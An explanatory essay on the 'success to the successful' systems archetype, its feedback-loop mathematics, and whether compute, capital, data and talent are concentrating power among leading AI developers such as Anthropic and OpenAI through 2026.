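# The "success to the successful" archetype and the concentration of power in AI

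## What is the "success to the successful" pattern, and when does an early lead last?

In the "success to the successful" pattern, several parties compete for one resource. The party doing better gets more of it, which helps that party do better still. The name comes from system dynamics, which Jay Forrester founded to explain how organisations and other systems change over time by tracing the loops of cause and effect inside them. Writers have found the pattern in board games, scientific careers, school funding and the car industry. It may also fit the AI industry, where computing power, capital, data and skilled people could all be going to the companies that already lead.

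An early lead does not always last. Whether it does depends in large part on how strongly success affects who gets more of the resource, which the standard diagram of the pattern does not specify.

### The two loops

System dynamics explains how systems behave with two kinds of feedback loop. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction. *Systems Archetype Basics*, a workbook for managers (Kim and Anderson, 1998), gives the example of anxious people at work, who make more mistakes and become more anxious as a result. The same loop can run the other way, with calmer people making fewer mistakes. In a balancing loop, a change causes a response that counteracts it, as when a room warms up and the thermostat turns the heating off.

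A system archetype is a recurring arrangement of such loops that tends to produce the same behaviour wherever it occurs. Forrester, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and others noticed several in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Kim and Anderson, a group that included Peter Senge catalogued them in the 1980s, and Senge then named them "systems archetypes" in his management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). Donella Meadows described the "success to the successful" archetype in *Thinking in Systems*, published posthumously in 2008. One of her examples is Monopoly, where players use the rent from their hotels to buy more hotels. Another is a contest in her neighbourhood that offered $100 for the best display of Christmas lights. The winning family spent the money on more lights, and the neighbours suspended the contest after the family had won three years in a row.

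The central variable in the diagram is the allocation of the resource to A instead of B, so one side's gain is the other's loss. When the allocation shifts towards A, A's resources increase and so does its success, which becomes a reason to shift the allocation further. The same shift reduces B's resources and success, and B's weaker results become another reason to favour A. Both loops are reinforcing, even though B's resources and success fall, because each loop shifts the allocation further towards A.

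Braun (2002), in *The System Archetypes*, illustrates this with two call centres in different parts of a country. The company allocates its resources in a way that lets one centre perform better. Managers come to look down on the other centre and cite its poor results as a reason not to put more money into it. Daniel Kim notes in *A Tale of Two Loops*, an article in The Systems Thinker, that new projects often return little or nothing at first and earn enough to justify further investment only beyond some threshold. If project A has passed the threshold and project B started later, a manager who compares their current returns will cut B before it has had as much time as A had. Kim likens this to judging a five-year-old against a ten-year-old.

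Kim and Anderson set three conditions for the pattern. The parties must compete for the same resource, so that more for one usually means less for the others. Having more of the resource must raise a party's success, and having less must lower it. If a party could do just as well on a smaller budget, a budget cut would not lead to worse results and then further cuts.

### How strongly resources follow success

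All of those conditions can hold and the lead can still fade. The arrows in the diagram give the direction of each effect and not its strength. To see why strength matters, suppose A and B divide a fixed pot of resources each round by this rule:

A's share = A^k / (A^k + B^k)

Here A and B are each side's success in the previous round, and the allocation exponent k sets how strongly resources follow success. If success in the next round is proportional to resources, the ratio of A to B becomes (A/B)^k after one round, and every further round raises it to the power k again. The table shows A's share of the total when A starts at 55 and B at 45, a ratio of about 1.22.

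| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 55% | 69% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55% | 83% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 55% | 96% |

At k = 1, resources are proportional to success, and the lead neither grows nor shrinks. At k = 2, A has nearly everything after four rounds. At k = 0.5, A receives more than B in every round, but its lead still shrinks because the extra is too small to sustain the gap. Whether a lead lasts therefore depends on how much more the leader gets.

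The exponent does not have to be large for A to dominate. At k = 1.1, A's share reaches 58% after five rounds, 63% after ten, 79% after twenty and 97% after thirty. Someone who watched only the first five rounds could easily conclude that the market was stable.

In practice, only part of a resource changes hands at a time. In *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, Catovic (2026) applies a similar formula to the attention people give to apps, but reallocates only a fixed fraction of the total each round. If that fraction is a tenth and k is 2, A needs eight rounds to get from 55% to 60%, where the simple version needs one, though both versions approach the same final split.

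Catovic also tried to match the model to Apple's App Store, where the top 1% of publishers take about 70% of downloads, and came closest with an exponent of around 0.6. This figure is rough because Catovic assumed the spread of quality among apps instead of measuring it, but it still suggests that a very unequal market may have an exponent below 1.

### Adding chance

In the table, whoever leads at the start never falls behind. Real contests involve luck, and the simplest model of that is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Each turn, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red equals the red share of the urn, so this is the case k = 1. The share of red eventually settles, and from this starting point every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Early draws matter most, because one more ball changes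 the shares far more in an urn of three than in an urn of three thousand.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, study the same process for other exponents, with customers in place of balls. When the exponent is below 1, equally attractive rivals end with equal shares regardless of their starting shares. When it is above 1, one rival wins every new customer from some point on.

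The break comes at exactly k = 1 because of how the waiting times add up. Suppose each side grows independently, and a side with n customers waits 1/n^k on average for the next one. With k = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. They add up to a finite total, so the side would grow to infinite size in a finite time. Whichever side does this first takes all the remaining customers before its rival can add another. With k = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so neither side reaches infinite size in a finite time.

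When k is above 1, the winner depends partly on luck. Luck matters less in a market that is already large, so the same percentage lead predicts the winner much less reliably in a young market. Gottfried and Grosskinsky restate a theorem that gives approximate odds for two equal rivals. With k = 2, a rival that starts with 55% of 20 customers wins the market about 78% of the time. With 55% of 100 customers, it wins about 96% of the time, and with 55% of 1,000, it is practically certain to win.

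Early results can mislead even more when the rivals have different feedback exponents. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) considers runs in which monopoly begins unusually late. In these runs, if the eventual winner's feedback is much stronger than the loser's, the loser wins most of the early rounds and then abruptly stops winning.

### Increasing returns, network effects and the Matthew effect

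Brian Arthur made this kind of process familiar in economics, where standard theory assumes diminishing returns. The Santa Fe Institute's web page on his work, *Increasing Returns*, illustrates diminishing returns with Norwegian hydropower. Once power companies have dammed the good sites, each further dam costs more, so hydropower and oil end up sharing the market. Under increasing returns, each customer who adopts a product makes it more attractive to the next.

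Arthur (1983) set out a model of this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a later version of which appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. Two types of buyer arrive in random order. One type prefers technology A, the other prefers B, and each technology becomes more valuable every time someone adopts it. Suppose the second type values B by 10 units more than A, and each earlier adoption adds 1 unit. As long as neither technology is far ahead, all buyers choose their favourite and the lead changes at random. Once A is more than ten adoptions ahead, even the people who prefer B buy A, and B never sells again.

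The worse technology can win even though every buyer chooses sensibly. Arthur assumes that nobody owns either technology, which limits how far his result applies to companies. An owner could change the outcome by cutting prices or buying the rival.

Network effects are one source of increasing returns. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from its track gauge when more of the connecting railways use the same gauge.

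Such effects can create a winner-take-all market, in which a small advantage leads to one or a few firms making nearly all the sales. But a market can become this concentrated without a feedback loop. In the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars, as Catovic summarises it, customers prefer the best supplier, and that supplier can serve a great many of them at little extra cost, so small differences in quality produce very large differences in income. If a better supplier came along, customers would have no reason to stay with the leader. High concentration alone therefore doesn't establish that "success to the successful" is at work.

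Sociologists call a closely related pattern the Matthew effect. Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* in 1968, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". He used interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Recognition also brings better research facilities, which help produce the next discovery.

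Merton's article illustrates what makes a resource contested. The French Academy decided early on to have only 40 members, so there was always somebody of equal talent in what he calls the forty-first chair. Descartes, Molière and Proust were all among those left out. The fixed number of seats, rather than anything about literary talent, made one writer's success another's failure.

### Growing faster is not the same as taking

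In the full archetype, one side grows at the other's expense. For example, A goes from 55 to 70 and B from 45 to 30 because resources that used to go to B now go to A. People often mistake growth alone for this pattern. If A goes from 55 to 110 while B goes from 45 to 90, both have doubled and their shares of the total are unchanged. If A instead triples to 165, B's share falls from 45% to about 35%, but B is still twice its old size and might have done no better had A never existed.

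Market shares alone don't show which of these is happening. They always add up to 100%, so B's share falls whether A takes B's customers or finds new ones.

Not every definition requires B to lose ground. Kim and Anderson also count cases in which B's success merely rises less than A's. Meadows (1996), in a column on school choice, called the pattern "especially perverse if it also penalizes losers", suggesting that it can exist without the penalty. This looser definition covers almost every market that has a leader. *Thinking in Systems* gives a more careful account of the consequences, in which losers are driven out when the environment is limited and everything the winner gains comes from them. Meadows compares this with two species that live on exactly the same resources. The one that uses them slightly better multiplies until nothing remains for the other.

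### Merit or a head start?

Even a clear case of the archetype does not show that the leader got ahead unfairly. Braun cautions that the pattern alone cannot show whether a gap in performance reflects real ability or starting conditions. He considers it useful because it prompts managers to ask, and they then have to trace the history of the gap to find out.

The allocation formula helps to explain why the final result is poor evidence of ability. Suppose B is 20% better than A at turning resources into success, and A again starts with a 55 to 45 lead. At k = 2, A wins everything despite being weaker, because its head start (a ratio of 1.22) is slightly larger than B's advantage (1.20). If B were 25% better, B would win everything. At k = 0.5, the effect of the head start fades and B ends with 59%, a lead larger than its advantage in ability. At exactly k = 1, any lasting difference in ability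 eventually decides the contest, however small. A dominant firm might therefore be the best in its field or the earliest, and its dominance would look much the same in either case.

Braun also writes that archetypes are "rarely sufficient models in and of themselves", because they leave out variables that matter in the particular organisation. The most important omission here is probably whatever restrains the leader. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes III* (2016) describes "success to the successful" as the only growth archetype whose reinforcing engine meets no limits. Yet Braun, discussing the "limits to growth" archetype, insists that growth always meets resistance. Both can be true if the limits exist but lie outside the diagram. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows describes how competition reduced the many American car makers to three, and she credits antitrust law with preventing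 a monopoly.

A claim that some industry follows the pattern, AI included, should therefore come with answers to three questions:

- **Is the resource contested?** More for the leader has to mean less for somebody else, and not just a smaller share of a growing total.
- **Does the resource follow success more than proportionally?** Gottfried and Grosskinsky admit that one can barely measure feedback of this kind in real systems. The practical test is whether the leader's share keeps rising when its rivals are about as good.
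- **What pushes back?** The answer could be a physical limit, a law, or a cheaper way for rivals to catch up, and it matters whether this acts before the losers have left the market.

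## Do computing power, capital, data and talent compound for leading AI developers?

Four feedback loops could help the leading AI companies pull further ahead: computing power and capital, partnerships with cloud companies, user data, and skilled staff. Each loop has several links, and one weak link can be enough to stop a lead from growing. The evidence is weakest for user data and strongest for computing power, because researchers can estimate how many chips a company uses and some companies publish what they spend.

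### Compute and capital

The first loop concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable available. A better model brings a developer more revenue and makes investors more willing to fund the company. The developer spends the money on compute, the computing capacity for researching, training and running models. More compute then helps it train a better model.

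The economics of AI models favour large developers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain that training a model is a large fixed cost, while answering one more request costs relatively little. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The same model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, so its developer can recover the training cost from many markets. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether it will grow faster than training costs.

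Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example of how quickly a developer can turn its models into money and that money into compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. By October it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed a stock-market listing of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion. Its spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI.

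The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
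| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. OpenAI's growth is clearer because it has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, by about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion from power to chips assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia sold overall.

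#### Is compute contested?

The total supply of AI compute has been growing, so one developer's growth has not had to come at another's expense. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation at the time, which would give the five developers about 38%. The estimate assumes that chips start work three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. Smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media, probably use much of the rest.

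The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's more than quadrupled. OpenAI added nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents that year, more than half of which (about 770,000) it needed just to keep its share constant.

Competition for computing power seems to be intensifying. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI considers buying by OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Their buying raises prices for everyone, including Anthropic. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts, and this was one of the main reasons it made an operating loss.

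Compute has also moved directly from a weaker developer to a stronger one. In 2026, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. The deal resembles the archetype but doesn't fully fit it, because SpaceXAI receives billions of dollars a year in rent and plans to expand a second site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which could leave it with more compute than it rented out.

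A small difference in growth rates would eventually make compute much more contested. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five, and could then grow little faster than chip production. More recent figures still suggest that leading developers are outgrowing the total. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. The comparison is rough because spending and capacity are different measures. The spending figures also suggest that the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is closing, which is the opposite of what the archetype predicts for those two.

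#### Where the loop could break

Having more compute than its rivals does not reliably give a developer a better model. Korinek and Vipra describe "scaling laws" that predict how much a model improves with more training compute, but these laws compare models built in similar ways, so they don't predict which company will have the better model when companies use different methods. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in autonomous coding tasks.

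A developer that falls behind may also lose revenue quickly. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz links this to a period when its models compared less well with the competition. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice, but the company would still owe much of its compute bill. A large compute commitment therefore helps a developer while its models are popular but could seriously harm it when they are not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for a low-growth scenario for this reason.

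### Cloud partnerships

Few developers own the chips they use. They rent most of their chips from cloud companies, some of which also invest in them. This creates a second loop, in which a cloud company invests in a developer and the developer spends much of the money in the investor's data centres. The rent and the rising value of its shares then give the cloud company more to invest.

In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and the developers had committed to spend money on their investors' cloud services. Staff also found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies, which all develop AI models of their own, sensitive technical and business information that others might be unable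 to get. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, warned that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The study did not measure whether any start-up had gone without compute as a result.

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated since then. The five largest hyperscalers, the biggest owners of data centres, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Partnerships with developers can't explain all of this. Meta, for instance, is not a major cloud company, and it uses much of its compute to select posts and advertisements.

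Anthropic's commitments show the scale of these contracts. In an amendment to its listing documents on 10 November 2026, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due within a year and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in October was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

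Minimum payments to the three cloud companies that have invested in Anthropic make up less than a third of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Once the cloud companies deliver the capacity, Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses it. On top of Google's minimum, Anthropic expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of compute based on Google's chips.

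#### Who gains from the loop?

The cloud companies seem to bear less risk than Anthropic in these deals. If Anthropic does well, they earn rent and their shares gain value, and if it does only moderately well, they still earn the minimum. They also have some power over a competitor. Anthropic warned in its listing documents that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

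Hyperscalers that invest in AI developers do not necessarily get control of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". The developers, in turn, gain access to far more compute than they could have built themselves. Amazon and Google helped fund Anthropic when OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, was well ahead. The partnerships therefore produced a strong challenger among developers even as the hyperscalers' share of the underlying chips was rising.

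The loop depends on the developer continuing to spend its money with its investor, and this link has weakened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from all three of its cloud investors and from SpaceX, and it has begun to lease data centres that its partners will run solely for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic also needs its investors' money less than it did. Its revenue in one quarter of 2026 was not far below the total investment the FTC counted across all three partnerships.

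### User data

The third loop is the data flywheel. People use a product and generate data, the developer uses the data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more people.

#### A simple model of the flywheel

Suppose that company A has twice as many users as company B and that every user generates the same amount of data.

1. A collects twice as much data as B.
2. Quality rises in proportion to data raised to a power b. If b is 0.1, twice as much data makes A's product about 7% better.
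3. People choose between the products according to quality, and the ratio of A's users to B's becomes the ratio of their quality raised to a power s. If s is 5, being 7% better gives A about 1.4 times as many users as B.

A still leads, but its lead has shrunk from 2 to 1.4. Here b × s has the same effect as the allocation exponent k in the previous section, so the flywheel favours one firm only if b × s is above 1. With b at 0.1, s has to be above 10, which means a product that is 7% better would have to attract more than twice as many users.

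This becomes harder if most of the useful data come from elsewhere. If usage data make up only a tenth of the total and both companies have the rest, a small lead in users improves quality by about a tenth as much as before, so s would have to exceed about 100.

The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Korinek and Vipra summarise, concluded that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. That firm then learns more from its next batch of data than the leader learns from its own.

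The simple model leaves out users' habits. People often stay with a product they know even when another is slightly better, and Korinek and Vipra think this makes it much harder for a competitor to win users from a dominant company. Habit can preserve a lead even if usage data don't improve the product.

#### What the evidence supports

The exponents above are illustrative, and most public evidence on their actual size for language models is indirect. Korinek and Vipra accept that having more users helps improve a model's quality, but write that user data are "not the main source of quality gains". This is their interpretation of how developers build models, not an experimental result.

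The early history of xAI, now SpaceXAI, fits their view. Musk founded it in March 2023, when ChatGPT already had many users, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models. OpenAI's lead in usage data evidently did not keep a well-funded newcomer out. But xAI could also draw on posts from the social network X, and its success does not show how much usage data improved OpenAI's own models.

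Usage data may be more valuable for coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. When a programmer keeps or deletes an agent's work, the agent's developer learns whether the work was good. But developers can get similar feedback without customers by having a model write code and testing it. More generally, they can generate artificial training data, which Korinek and Vipra describe as a way to substitute compute for data. This lets a company with few users and plenty of money catch up, and it makes the first loop more important than the third.

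The step from more usage data to a better product is therefore the most doubtful. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a developer's usage data and compare the results. Only the developers have the data to do this, and they have little commercial reason to publish what they find.

### Talent

Skilled researchers want good pay, colleagues they can learn from and enough compute to try out their ideas. Leading developers can offer all of these, and the people they hire help them stay ahead. Korinek and Vipra report that companies often recruit by offering access to compute. New companies usually have to hire people away from the leaders and pay them extra to move. Good engineers also make training more efficient, so their employer gets more out of the same chips.

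In the short run, talent is more clearly contested than compute. It takes years to learn how to build frontier models, and a researcher who joins one company is no longer available to another. Universities have also lost talent to industry. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which could leave fewer people to teach the next generation.

Larger companies have sometimes hired most of a smaller rival's staff at once. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. The FTC's staff also raised access to engineering talent as a possible problem with cloud partnerships, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025).

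Yet a company does not have to lead in AI to attract top researchers. In 2025, while trying to catch up, Meta offered them enormous pay packages and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta could afford this because it makes its money from advertising, which does not depend on having the best model.

The loop is weakest at retaining talent, which is harder than hiring it. Employees take much of what they know with them when they leave, and their employer's success makes it easier for them to raise money for their own company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, founded xAI in 2023. By the end of 2025, Anthropic and xAI together were using about as much compute as OpenAI.

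## Is the AI industry concentrating, or do challengers catch up?

If the loops in compute, capital, data and talent are strong, the leading companies' shares of the industry should keep rising. Anthropic and OpenAI already earn far more from their models than other specialised developers do. But the company in first place changed in 2026, and models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best.

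### How concentrated is each part of the industry?

A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms more weight. A market with four equal firms scores 2,500, while a market with one firm at 70% and three at 10% each scores 5,200. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

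Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for several steps in the AI supply chain, as of July 2026.

| Part of the industry | HHI | Largest share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI models | about 1,150 | 19% (one provider) |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 63% (three companies together) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 57% (one company) |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 90% (TSMC) |
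| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | about 10,000 | 100% (ASML) |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI processor, advanced packaging joins the two, and extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest circuits. Akimitsu argues that public debate is mostly about models, the least concentrated part of the chain.

The high scores for chipmaking don't show that one AI developer is pulling ahead of another. All the leading developers need advanced chips, so a shortage of ASML's machines would hold them all back. It would give them an advantage only if they could outbid everyone else for the remaining chips.

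### Different markets, different answers

The score of 1,150 for models comes from one platform, OpenRouter, through which software developers send requests to models from many companies. Akimitsu cautions that it is a snapshot, not a census of model use. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most, since they chose a platform that makes switching easy.

The score is based on how many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, OpenRouter counts, and it ignores their price. In July, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's share of OpenRouter at about 12% of tokens but roughly half of spending. A firm with half of a market adds 2,500 to the index on its own, so OpenRouter is highly concentrated by spending, though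 not by tokens.

Revenue across the industry can give a still higher score. Anthropic calculated its October revenue figure of $81 billion a year by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes. A month later, the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's figure at about $50 billion. If six leading Chinese firms together earn a tenth as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in line with the estimate in EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026), then Anthropic has 56% of the total, OpenAI 35% and the Chinese firms 9%. The HHI is near 4,400, between the scores for two equal firms (5,000) and three (3,333).

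This calculation leaves out Google and many smaller sellers. Google's revenue from its models is hard to separate from its other revenue, and Epoch AI once had to estimate it from traffic to Google's website and app. Another approach is to compare the two leaders with the whole market for generative AI, which was approaching $200 billion a year in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic then had about 33% of that market and OpenAI about 20%, and together these shares add only about 1,450 to the index. The full index also depends on how the other sellers divide the remaining $95 billion.

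The two leaders also count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic records the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI records only its own cut. If counting the full price raised OpenAI's revenue to $70 billion, for example, the HHI in the first calculation would fall only to about 4,200, but Anthropic's lead would shrink by nearly two thirds.

The answer also depends on whether models are grouped by organisation or by country. When Akimitsu counts the frontier models that each organisation released in 2025, the index is only about 490. By country, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all of these models come from the United States and China. The 2026 figure is provisional, since it covers just 23 models released by July.

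A single score also can't show whether the same firms stay in front. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) proposes a set of indicators, including how easily firms enter and grow, how much their positions change, and how easily customers switch.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

OpenAI had a large early lead. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the product helped raise its annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023. At the start of 2025, OpenAI was earning about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic about $1 billion.

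Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year if both companies' growth trends continued, but warned that growth this fast often slows. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter, with revenue of $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in three months, helped by its coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% as ChatGPT's growth slowed.

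The difference in accounting probably doesn't explain the result. To close the gap, OpenAI would have needed another $4.9 billion, nearly three quarters of the revenue it reported, from the uncounted part of its partners' sales.

OpenAI's huge user base didn't protect its lead. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese article about a report by Epoch AI, notes that only about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025. Serving the nonpaying users cost OpenAI $3.9 billion a year.

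The change of leader rules out a simple version of the archetype in which the first company to get ahead stays ahead. Anthropic could still pull away, especially as its spending on compute is growing faster than OpenAI's. But so far its revenue has not grown relative to OpenAI's. It was about 1.7 times as large in the second quarter and about 1.6 times as large on the autumn figures.

The two companies could also be pulling ahead of everyone else. Their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Every other specialised developer was below $1 billion at its latest count, in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. Anthropic was also not a typical challenger, because Amazon and Google backed it. Its success shows that a well-funded rival can overtake the leader, but not that a newcomer can.

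The evidence on the rest of the field is mixed. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's investment in AI infrastructure at about 15% to 20% of the US level. Yet some Chinese developers are growing faster than the leaders, from a much lower base. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news article on the same research, reports that Z.ai's annualised revenue rose about twentyfold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

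Investors also value followers more highly relative to their revenue than leaders. The article gives valuations of about 21 times annualised revenue for Anthropic, 34 for OpenAI, 50 for Moonshot and 163 for DeepSeek. If valuations indicate how much money a company can raise, capital rises less than proportionally with revenue among these companies, so the allocation exponent is below 1. But these valuations depend on expected growth and could fall quickly if it doesn't happen.

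Google is a third contender, though rankings by revenue often omit it. In October, its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher.

### What helps challengers catch up?

Several balancing loops work against the leaders, but some of them help established rivals more than newcomers.

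#### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year. Customers whose needs stay the same can therefore switch to much cheaper models, which gives smaller developers a chance to win them.

Even with these savings, a newcomer may not be able to afford to build the next leading model, because the leaders benefit from them too and keep spending more. The leaders can also cut their prices. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) writes that OpenAI reduced the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win customers. A start-up with little other income would struggle to match a cut like that.

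#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit how long a leader can stay clearly ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag also depends on the task, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer one in cybersecurity.

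Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes open models as trailing closed ones by about four months, a gap that resets with every release cycle. If the leaders' extra compute were giving them a compounding advantage, we would expect the gap to grow. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this is doubtful because the gap keeps reopening.

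A challenger that catches up doesn't always profit from it. On 26 August Z.ai released the weights of its GLM 5.3 Flash model and offered the model on OpenRouter at half price. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's usage on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, 张 reports. Total use of the model rose by 17% in that time, but Z.ai's traffic fell by 70%.

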